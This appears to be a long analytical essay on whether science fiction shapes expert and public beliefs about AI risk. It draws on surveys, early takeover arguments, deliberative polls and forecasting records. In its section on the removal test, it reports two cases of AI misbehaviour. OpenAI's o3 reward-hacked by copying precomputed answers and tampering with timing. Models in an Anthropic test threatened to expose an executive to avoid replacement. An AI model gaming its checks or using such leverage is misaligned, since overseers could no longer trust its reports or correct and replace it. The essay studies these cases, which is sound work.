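These counts measure how often researchers mention fiction in print. Films could double a researcher's estimate of the danger without her ever mentioning one in a paper. One team borrowed HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave" for the title of a paper on disagreements between people and machines, but the title doesn't show how likely they thought a takeover was.

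### Reagan's question

The best-known case of a film affecting which dangers officials investigate is *WarGames*. According to *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

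New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. Documents from the time suggest a less dramatic story. Congress was already interested in computer crime, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on it more than eight months before the film opened. The directive itself began as a revision of a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. A working group met on 29 August 1983 to rewrite that policy, according to a note sent with a September draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The note doesn't mention *WarGames*, but officials had no particular reason to mention the film in a routine note.

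According to the same note, adding computers to the draft significantly changed the policy's scope. The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), still covered computers and also continued programmes begun under the 1977 policy. Reagan's question may have started the revision, sped it up or helped to get computers included. The documents don't show which, but they make it likely that the government already had some concern before the film.

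*WarGames* depicted a real weakness. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in a 1967 paper that outsiders could break into networked computers. In 1980 the film's writers worried that their plot was implausible, so they went to see Ware, who had helped design software for the command centre in their script. He told them that the centre's computer was supposed to be closed to outside telephone lines, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home.

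*WarGames* was therefore better evidence than most films. If the computer had been sealed off, Ware would presumably have told the writers, and they might have changed the plot. So the film's likelihood ratio for the claim that an outsider could get in was probably well above 1, although Reagan had no way of knowing this when he watched it. Ware's advice gave much less support to the idea that a computer might then almost start a nuclear war.

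Nothing in this history suggests that the film distorted Reagan's judgement about computer security. In Kaplan's account, Reagan asked a question rather than offering an estimate, and he asked someone who could find the answer. The film had exposed a real weakness, though people disagreed about the remedy. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, later called the directive a positive step. Defenders of civil liberties objected that it gave too much power to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that was not allowed to spy on Americans.

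*WarGames* is a poor guide to how often films help officials in this way. Vessey was used to such questions from Reagan, according to Kaplan, but historians have less reason to write about the ones that led nowhere. To judge whether films usually draw a president's attention to real problems, someone would have to count those questions too.

### Experts and the public

If films frighten people who know little about AI, experts should be calmer than the public, and a Pew Research Center survey found that they are. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. In the same survey, 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

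A German team found a similar gap. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts about 71 possible developments, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts generally thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risks less weight relative to benefits when judging whether a development was good or bad overall. The two groups nearly agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI, but differed over whether it should decide legal cases or make political decisions.

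Each person rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so about 25 experts judged each one. That is too few to say much about how experts see any single development, including the one about AI considering humans a threat. The overall pattern is more reliable because it combines all the ratings.

The gap doesn't show that films caused the public's worries, since experts have seen *The Terminator* too. Experts also chose to work on AI, earn their living from it and are less likely to lose their jobs to it soon, all of which could make them more optimistic about it. Nor does knowing more about AI always reassure people. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. They also cite Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements have made people more aware of existential risk. If so, some of the public's fear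 of AI may have come from experts rather than films.

### How wording changes the answers

The Pew figures describe broad attitudes. Someone can expect AI to do the country good and still think there is a 10% chance that it ends in catastrophe. The usual source for probabilities is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

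A different group of researchers answered a version that specified a catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. Yet losing control of AI is only one way it could cause a catastrophe, so that outcome can't be more probable than all AI-caused catastrophes together. The second wording may have made the danger easier to picture. It could have reminded researchers of Skynet or, equally, of an argument in a technical paper. Many people also answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when opinions have shifted only slightly.

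Wording made an even bigger difference to forecasts of when AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to fully take over every occupation, which seems to require much the same abilities, and the 50% date was 2116. Since wording can move expert forecasts by 69 years, a small difference between researchers who like science fiction and those who don't would be very hard to interpret unless everyone had answered identical questions.

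AI has advanced a great deal since these answers were collected three years ago. A much smaller survey by Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts for their opinions and how familiar they were with the arguments about AI risk. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That counts against the theory that experts worry about AI because they know the films but not the arguments, although people who are already worried have more reason to read the arguments.

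In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on shorter-term questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38%. Both groups had presumably grown up with much the same films, so films can explain this eightfold difference only if they affected the two groups differently, for example by attracting worried people to AI research.

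People can also misread what an expert survey measured. Brauner and colleagues write that a third of the experts in an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom considered the development of superintelligence bad or extremely bad. The respondents actually gave a probability of about one in three to a bad or extremely bad outcome. That describes a field that is, on average, quite unsure, rather than one with a pessimistic minority.

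### Turing, Wiener and Good

People who fear a takeover often reply that mathematicians warned of it decades before *The Terminator*. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them eventually to take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, pointed to programs that had learned to play draughts better than the people who wrote them. He argued that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was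 docile enough to tell us how to control it.

But all three also drew on stories. Turing said the machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon", an 1872 novel. Wiener used Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who can't stop an enchanted broom, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a charm grants wishes in horrible ways. Good thought it curious that people so seldom discussed the problem of control outside science fiction, and wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

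Scientists also influenced fiction. Butler's novel developed ideas from his 1863 newspaper article, which applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Jordan and colleagues mention that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did too. A researcher who seems to have got an idea from HAL may therefore have got it indirectly from other researchers.

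We can judge the influence of the stories by removing them and seeing what remains of each argument. Without the enchanted broom, Wiener's argument still has the draughts programs and a general point about machines that act faster than people can correct them. Good's argument doesn't depend on a story, so a critic would have to dispute its premises whether or not fiction influenced him, for example by arguing that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Turing's case is weaker because he gave little support for his prediction beyond the expectation that machines would learn quickly.

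These three men don't count as three independent sources, because Good worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker and the two knew each other's ideas. A serious argument made in 1965 also doesn't show why someone believes in a takeover today. A researcher who cites Good could still have got the fear from James Cameron's films.

### A test for experts

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether fiction predicts the probabilities that experts give. A survey could test this with a regression:

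log odds of catastrophe = *a* + *b* × fiction + *c* × subfield + *d* × familiarity with the arguments + ... + error

On a log-odds scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 20% to 33%, because both roughly double the odds. Using this scale stops a few very high answers from dominating the result. An answer of 0% has no log odds, so the researchers should also check whether their conclusion holds when they rank the answers from lowest to highest.

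The survey would need roughly 780 experts to reliably detect a correlation of 0.1, about the size that cultivation researchers usually find. Grace and colleagues surveyed more than three times as many. A survey the size of Field's, with 111 experts, would be likely to detect only a correlation of about 0.26 or more.

Every respondent should get the same question about AI catastrophe, and most should answer it before seeing any questions about fiction. The survey should then list particular books and films and ask when respondents first encountered each one, because reading the *Culture* novels as a teenager might have the opposite effect to watching *The Terminator*. Interviewers for *Predicting Research Interest in AI Alignment* asked AI researchers whether they had heard of AI safety and AI alignment. Asking them to explain an argument for AI takeover and an objection to it would be better,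 since people can recognise a term without understanding it.

Controlling for familiarity could hide part of fiction's effect, just as controlling for a love of technology could hide the effect of *Star Trek*. If *2001* led a student to read Good, and Good's argument raised her estimate, the increase would count as an effect of the argument. That is reasonable in a test for distortion, because she now has a reason she can defend.

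A bigger problem is that everyone in the survey chose to become an expert. Suppose that half of 400 students are science fiction fans, half are optimistic about AI, and 100 are both, so the two traits are unrelated. All the fans and optimists go into AI research, and the other 100 students don't. Among the researchers, only half of the 200 fans are optimists, but all 100 non-fans are. Fans would look more worried even though fiction had changed nobody's expectations. A survey could check for this by including people who studied computing but went into other work, or by questioning students before they choose a field and following them for several years.

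Even a reliable link would not show whether fans or non-fans were closer to the truth. A small experiment within the survey would help. A random half of the experts could answer the questions about films before giving their probabilities, as in Young and Carpenter's study of killer robots. If their probabilities were noticeably higher or lower than the other half's, the difference would be hard to defend, because an AI researcher learns nothing new about AI from being reminded of HAL.

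## Testing what a particular belief rests on

A survey of a thousand experts can show whether the science fiction fans among them give higher estimates on average, but not whether one person has good grounds for a particular belief. An investigator can test a belief by comparing its features with those of films and technical arguments, by setting the stories aside to see what remains of it, or by estimating what people would believe if they knew more. Each test can mislead, so they work best together.

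The beliefs that "robots will come to hate us" and that "capable AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend" are good test cases because people often treat them as the same worry.

### The feature test

Screenwriters and AI researchers need different things from a dangerous machine:

| | What a plot needs | What the technical argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A robot that actors can play or fight | None, since software can act through the internet |
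| Motive | Hatred, revenge or a wish to rule | A goal that differs from the one its makers intended |
| Turning point | The machine suddenly becomes conscious | The machine becomes capable enough |
| Struggle | A war that people can win | Oversight too weak to notice or correct the problem |

Before anyone mentions films, the investigator asks someone to describe in their own words what they expect and to estimate how probable it is. Two coders who haven't seen the estimate record which features appear in the description. The investigator then removes one feature at a time and asks for a new estimate, for example by saying "Suppose machines never become conscious."

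Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20% and the chance of machine consciousness at 50%. He says that without consciousness the chance of a takeover would be only 2%. To be consistent, he must put it at 38% if machines do become conscious, since the average of 38% and 2% is 20%. This means he thinks consciousness makes a takeover 19 times as likely. If he can't explain why an unconscious machine would be so much safer, films have probably influenced his belief, since machines in films often become dangerous when they become conscious.

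Another sign of distortion is giving a detailed scenario a higher probability than a more general version of it. "Robots will come to hate us and take over" can't be more probable than "AI will take over", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Someone who rates the robot scenario as more probable has treated its vividness as evidence.

Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence, on the website Read the Sequences, gives a good example of features that appear together for no reason. The Borg in *Star Trek* are people with machine implants, and they are cold, pitiless and dressed in black. Yudkowsky wrote that when someone mentions linking brains to computers, journalists wonder whether the future will contain Borg, but don't ask why such a link would make people less nice. In the feature test, we ask that kind of question about every part of a belief.

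The belief that robots will come to hate us does badly on this test because it consists almost entirely of a body and a motive, which aren't part of the technical argument. The belief about unintended goals does well because it is about goals and capability, and could come true without anyone building a robot or giving it feelings.

Many people who expect a takeover don't seem to think it requires feelings. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 228 of the 1,222 respondents ticked "take over the world" as something AI can do, but only 87 ticked "feel emotion". Even if all 87 also ticked takeover, at least 141 of the 228, or 62%, ticked takeover but not emotion. The question was about what AI can do, though, so some of them may have thought feelings would come later.

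An investigator using this test can wrongly conclude that a belief rests on fiction when the person is only using a film as shorthand. Someone who says "Skynet" may mean only "a system we can't switch off", so the investigator should ask for a description. The test can also miss a poorly grounded belief when the person has picked up the vocabulary. Someone who learned the phrase "misaligned goals" from a podcast may have no better grounds for their belief than someone who fears metal skeletons.

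Some features of a belief don't help show whether it came from a plot or an argument, because they appear in both. For example, Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down, and researchers also argue that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off.

### The removal test

In the removal test, the investigator asks a person for a probability and every reason behind it, then crosses out the reasons that depend on events in a story. The investigator would cross out "Skynet fought back when they tried to switch it off" but keep the general argument about switching machines off, even if the person first heard it in a film, because anyone can check the reasoning. The person then makes a new estimate from the remaining reasons. A fall from 30% to 5% would suggest that most of the original confidence had no support outside fiction.

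People tend to stick to a number they have already given, so a low-effort version of this test will find too little distortion. It's better to show the surviving reasons to several people who know the subject, without the original number, and ask what probabilities those reasons could support. If none of them goes above 10%, the person who said 30% needs to justify the higher estimate.

The investigator should ask "Why do you think so?" rather than "Where did you get that idea?" because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people are sometimes unaware that something has affected their response, or even that it was there. In one experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Asked why, they hardly ever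 mentioned the words, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own judgements, they mostly rely on general theories about what causes what. If that is right, people could overlook a film's influence on their beliefs or see influence where there was none. A man whose views on AI were shaped by seeing *The Terminator* at twelve may sincerely say that films had nothing to do with them. A woman who worries about AI because of an article she has forgotten may blame *The Terminator*, relying on the common belief that films frighten people.

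Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and reanalysed a related experiment to show that its participants had some access to their own mental processes. The detergent experiment also relied on priming, an effect that later studies have often failed to reproduce. The research is a good reason not to take people's accounts of what influenced them at face value, but it doesn't show that those accounts are worthless.

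People can invent reasons afterwards, so asking for them doesn't completely solve the problem. But the removal test measures whether a belief has other support, not what caused it. If someone got an idea from a film and later found good arguments for it, her belief should pass the test.

An investigator can avoid relying on people's self-knowledge by testing a group. A random half immediately estimates the probability that the belief is true. The other half first writes down the best reasons for and against it, leaving out any that involve a story, and then gives an estimate. If the second half's average is much lower, some of the quick estimates rested on something people couldn't state as a reason. Asking for reasons on only one side would spoil the comparison, because people can persuade themselves by listing them.

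The test unfairly favors articulate people, who can give many reasons for almost any belief, over people who struggle to explain theirs. A nurse may worry about AI because hundreds of researchers signed a statement about extinction, but be unable to reconstruct any of their arguments. Trusting people who have studied a subject is reasonable, so her reason shouldn't be crossed out, although someone then has to test the researchers' reasons.

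### What remains of the two beliefs

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25% chance that robots will come to hate us. When she sets the films aside, she still has two reasons for believing this. Chatbots have occasionally threatened users, as Microsoft's Bing did in February 2023, and machines might one day have feelings and something to resent. Neither reason is silly, but a chatbot learns from human writing and can produce an angry sentence whether or not it feels anything.

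Her belief also requires several things to be true at once. If she gives machines a 20% chance of having feelings, a 20% chance that those feelings would then include hatred of people in general, and a 50% chance that those machines would control robots, her overall estimate should be 2%. To defend her original 25%, she would need to give each of the three a chance of about 63%. These numbers are made up, but multiplying them is a fair way to check whether she believes every part of her claim.

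The belief about unintended goals keeps most of its support, because engineers have seen small versions of the problem. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, submitted it as its own, and interfered with the timing. o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% at another, larger set. When METR described this kind of behaviour and asked whether it was what the user wanted, o3 answered no all ten times.

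The makers had intended o3 to solve problems, but training had apparently taught it to get high scores, and it tampered with a timer. The incident involved none of the hatred, awakening or war of a film about AI.

METR's results are better evidence than some more famous ones. In 2025 Anthropic had models manage email at an invented company and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Several threatened to reveal the executive's affair. The result is worrying, but the set-up is itself a story, and a model trained on millions of stories may continue it in the expected way. (Whether fiction makes AI models behave worse is a separate question about training.) When a model cheats on a programming task, there is much less of a story for it to continue.

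This evidence strongly supports the claim that AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. It gives less support to the claim that they will escape human control, because that also depends on how capable they become and whether people notice and correct the problem. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 60% chance and cites only a model that cheated at programming has passed the removal test for the belief about unintended goals, but is trying to use that result to support the belief about catastrophe.

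### Simulating a better-informed public

An investigator might also ask what people would think if they knew more. It wouldn't be enough to quiz everyone and count only the opinions of those who do well, because they would differ from everyone else in age, income and education, and so wouldn't represent the public.

The political scientist Scott Althaus used a statistical simulation to deal with this. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains the method and makes the radical proposal that countries should use it to decide elections. It starts with a survey that asks people for their opinions, tests their knowledge, and records traits such as age, income, religion and party. The analyst then fits a model that predicts opinions from knowledge and the other traits:

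log odds of holding the belief = *a* + *b* × quiz score + *c* × age + *d* × education + ...

Next, the analyst sets every respondent's quiz score to the maximum and leaves everything else unchanged. The model predicts each person's new probability of holding the belief, and the average of these probabilities is the estimate of informed opinion. The difference between this estimate and the share who actually hold the belief is the effect of missing information.

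For example, suppose a retired teacher has answered two of six questions about AI correctly, and her predicted chance of agreeing that AI systems may pursue unintended goals is 20%. If each correct answer adds 0.2 to the log odds, raising her score to six adds 0.8, which multiplies her odds by about 2.2. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.56, and her probability from 20% to 36%. Her age and occupation stay the same, so the model isn't predicting the opinions of a young programmer.

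Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to a survey of 2,194 people in Britain that included six knowledge questions. It raised the estimate of support for staying in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%. In Althaus's work on American opinion, the average change in an individual's probability was 12.8 percentage points, but the average change in public opinion was 6.5 points, because individual changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

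A large gap between actual and simulated opinion would be a reason to doubt a belief about AI. If 40% of people agreed that robots will come to hate us, and the simulation lowered this to 15%, ignorance would apparently account for much of the belief. But the simulation couldn't show that the belief came from films. To test that, the investigator would have to combine it with the feature test and see whether the parts of people's beliefs that resemble plots shrank the most.

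The biggest weakness is that nobody assigned people their knowledge at random. People who know a lot about AI may have studied it because they already loved or feared it. Controlling for those attitudes has the same drawback as controlling for a love of technology in surveys of viewers. There may also be hardly any retired teachers with perfect scores, in which case the model's estimate of their opinions is based on those of other people.

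It also matters which knowledge questions a study asks. Althaus tested general political knowledge, such as who holds which office. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens showed that this misses the effect of particular facts. When he told randomly chosen people that the crime rate had been falling, or that foreign aid was a tiny part of the federal budget, their opinions about prisons and aid changed. The effect was largest among people who already knew a lot about politics, so people can score well on a general quiz without knowing the relevant facts.

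A quiz about AI should therefore include facts that bear on the belief. People on each side should choose half of them, because a quiz written by one side would make that side's opinion look like the informed one. Someone worried about AI pursuing unintended goals might ask whether models have cheated on their tests, while a sceptic might ask how John McCarthy's forecast for the summer of 1956 turned out.

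### Letting people deliberate

Researchers can also give people knowledge instead of simulating it. In a deliberative poll, they survey a representative sample, provide balanced briefing materials, let small groups discuss the subject and question competing experts, and then repeat the survey. When researchers used both this method and the simulation on the same people, the estimates were broadly similar. Changes in overall opinion were mostly modest, but substantial on a significant minority of issues.

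Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls about AI with Meta, the owner of Facebook. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe one held over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in four countries. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers another, with nearly 900 people in five countries. A further 319 Americans took part in November 2025, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) put the results of all three together. These are the shares who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives:

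| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
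| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The share rose every time, which could mean that people are gloomier about AI than they would be if they knew more. But the two American samples differed more from each other than either changed during deliberation. Before deliberating, the 2025 group was 11.6 points less positive than the 2023 group, and after deliberating it was still less positive than the 2023 group had been at the start.

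Deliberation also made some views of AI less favourable. In 2025, opposition to AI glasses that select what to record without the wearer's involvement rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. In 2023, agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

The polls included control groups, who answered both surveys without deliberating, but the table doesn't show how their answers changed. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control groups on about three dozen proposals for how chatbots should behave. Participants' answers changed significantly more than the control group's on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two such differences in each country.

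Even this comparison is imperfect. Of the people invited to the 2023 event, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, which required much less of them. In Germany, the two groups differed on 13 of 36 proposals before anyone deliberated. The researchers weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in them than most people are.

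The participants also learned less than one might hope. In 2025, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. The share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%, which could easily be chance. These quiz results lend some support to Althaus's objection that becoming well informed takes more than a few days, because people also need background knowledge and habits of thought that help them make sense of new facts.

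A citizens' assembly gives people more time, but usually asks them for recommendations rather than probabilities. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and got 734 survey responses. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted draw selected 40 of them.

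In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 81% worried about malicious uses such as hacking. The 40 members later agreed on 20 proposals and wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Nobody repeated the survey afterwards, so it is unknown whether the four days of discussion made them more or less worried.

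None of these figures measures either of the two beliefs about dangerous machines. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's other recent polls were on different subjects. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covered rules for algorithms that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. *People Shaping AI* covered AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, and found participants more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final step.

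The best hints come from studies other than deliberative polls. After reading the FrameWorks Institute's better definitions of AI, people focused less on AI as a conscious being, which suggests that information would weaken the belief in robots that hate us. In Severin Field's survey, the least worried experts were also the least familiar with arguments about unintended goals, so information might strengthen the belief that AI could pursue such goals, unless experts learned the arguments because they were already worried.

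The Harvard event described by Kestin and Soares shows why the choice of speakers matters. Beforehand, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates. Soares was the only invited advocate, and a sceptic with equal time might have led them to lower their estimates instead.

A proper test would ask a random sample of people how likely each belief is to be true, before and after they hear several experts who disagree, and compare the changes with those in a control group. Assuming, as for the earlier experiments, a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7, a test with 319 people in each group could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points. In practice it would need more people, because members of the same discussion group influence one another.

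### Dismissal and enthusiasm

The dismissal "That's just science fiction" should be tested in the same way as fear of AI. Yudkowsky wrote in Read the Sequences that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first compared it to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He likened starting with that comparison to a debate on gun control in which the host introduces one speaker as a "shooting freak". The speaker may still win, but has to spend the first ten minutes responding to the host's description.

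A danger's resemblance to a film is very weak evidence that it is unreal. Films depict dangers that scientists take seriously, such as pandemics, asteroid strikes and nuclear war, as well as ones they don't, such as vampires. The resemblance has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is also very weak evidence that the danger is real.

For the feature test, the investigator asks the sceptic to describe the danger he is rejecting. If he describes angry robots marching through a city, he may be right about the robots but never have considered the technical argument. It helps to ask him for separate probabilities of a robot army and of losing control of AI in any way at all. If he gives 0.1% for both, he probably has only the army in mind, because the broader claim includes the army and much else.

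The removal test excludes "it sounds like a film" as a reason for doubt, just as it excludes Skynet as a reason for worry. A sceptic may still have plenty of other arguments, such as that progress will slow, that companies have strong reasons to fix systems that misbehave, or that people have a long record of wrongly predicting disaster. If those arguments support his estimate of 0.1%, it passes the test. A low estimate is no more a sign of distortion than a high one. If the remaining arguments support only a higher figure, he should raise his estimate to match.

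Optimistic beliefs about AI can also follow fictional plots. In a hopeful story, a brilliant inventor makes one breakthrough, the machine turns out to be kind, and the disease is gone by the final scene. Like such a story, the claim that "AI will soon cure every disease" leaves out the experiments, clinical trials, factories and funding. An enthusiast who still gives the claim a high probability after considering those steps has passed the feature test. One who had never thought of them should revise their estimate.

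Some evidence links taking films seriously with hope about AI as well as fear. Among people in the survey by Nader and colleagues who gave definite answers to both questions, 83% of those who found AI in entertainment realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. The survey can't show which opinion came first, but a researcher who looks for distortion only among frightened people would miss this optimistic group.

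The removal test for enthusiasm should cross out *Star Trek* and treat product demonstrations with care. A demonstration is a real event, but a company chooses the one that worked. The result of a clinical trial can stay, though a trial of one tool for one disease is weak evidence about other diseases. The rises in the deliberative polls also need care, because Meta, which sells AI products, organised the forums with Stanford. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, but an enthusiast who relies on those figures should still want to see how the control groups' answers changed, just as a sceptic should want a control group for the Harvard talk.

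The investigator may also favour one side. One precaution is to have a worried person, a sceptic and an enthusiast agree on the list of plot features before anyone collects answers. Another is to remove the probabilities from people's lists of reasons before the judges see them, so that a judge who finds an estimate of 30% ridiculous can't mark the reasons down for it.

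## Checking predictions against what happened

People can have good reasons for a belief about AI and still be wrong. If they have given probabilities for many events, an investigator can later check which events happened and score the predictions without knowing the reasons behind them.

The usual measure is the Brier score. It compares each probability with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

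Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

The score rewards resolution as well as calibration. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes resolution as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another says 60% on five days, including the three wet ones, and 0% on the rest. He is also perfectly calibrated, since it rained on three of his five 60% days, but he scores a better 0.12 because he could tell likely days from unlikely ones.

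This method works badly for predictions of human extinction. If humanity survives the century, someone who put the risk at 20% will score 0.04 and someone who put it at 0.1% will score almost zero. If it goes extinct, nobody will be left to work out the scores. So the only result anyone could record would favour the lower estimate, even if the higher one was more reasonable.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find earlier events that could stand in for the final outcome. Investigators can still score people on other predictions, then ask how much they can infer from those scores about the same people's views on catastrophe.

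### Science fiction writers as forecasters

The economist Tyler Cowen once asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, and warned against looking only at those famous for getting big things right. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, answered with a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein he had asked the research firm Arb to carry out in 2022. These three writers were famous because people enjoyed their stories, so choosing them didn't bias the sample toward successful forecasters.

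Arb collected 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no existing trend to go on. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and leave out the ambiguous ones:

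| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| About what technology can do | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficult | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
| Difficult, about what technology can do, and dated | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much easier to make, such as that there would be no time travel.

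Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, called the three writers "mediocre" but not hopeless. He was answering people who think nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, and the figures are good enough to answer them. But the figures don't show that the writers were reliable, and the most impressive one, Asimov's 83%, comes from only six predictions.

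The results depend heavily on how ambiguous predictions are scored. If Asimov's 14 ambiguous predictions all count as wrong, his overall hit rate falls from 44% to 35%, and if they all count as right, it rises to 56%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The difficulty ratings were also partly subjective. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Arb first rated this as difficult and later lowered the rating, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

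A hit rate also can't show whether someone was overconfident. Karnofsky mentions *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Later reviewers judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. If Kahn and Wiener were 90% sure of each forecast, their Brier score would be 0.45, which is much worse than if they had said 50% every time. If they were 45% sure of each, it would be about 0.25. The three science fiction writers gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their scores.

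Accuracy scores for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting very rapid progress, depend heavily on who does the scoring. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, but Dan Luu scored the list of predictions Diamandis had cited at 7%. Another project, which Karnofsky describes, found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, while his predictions about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right.

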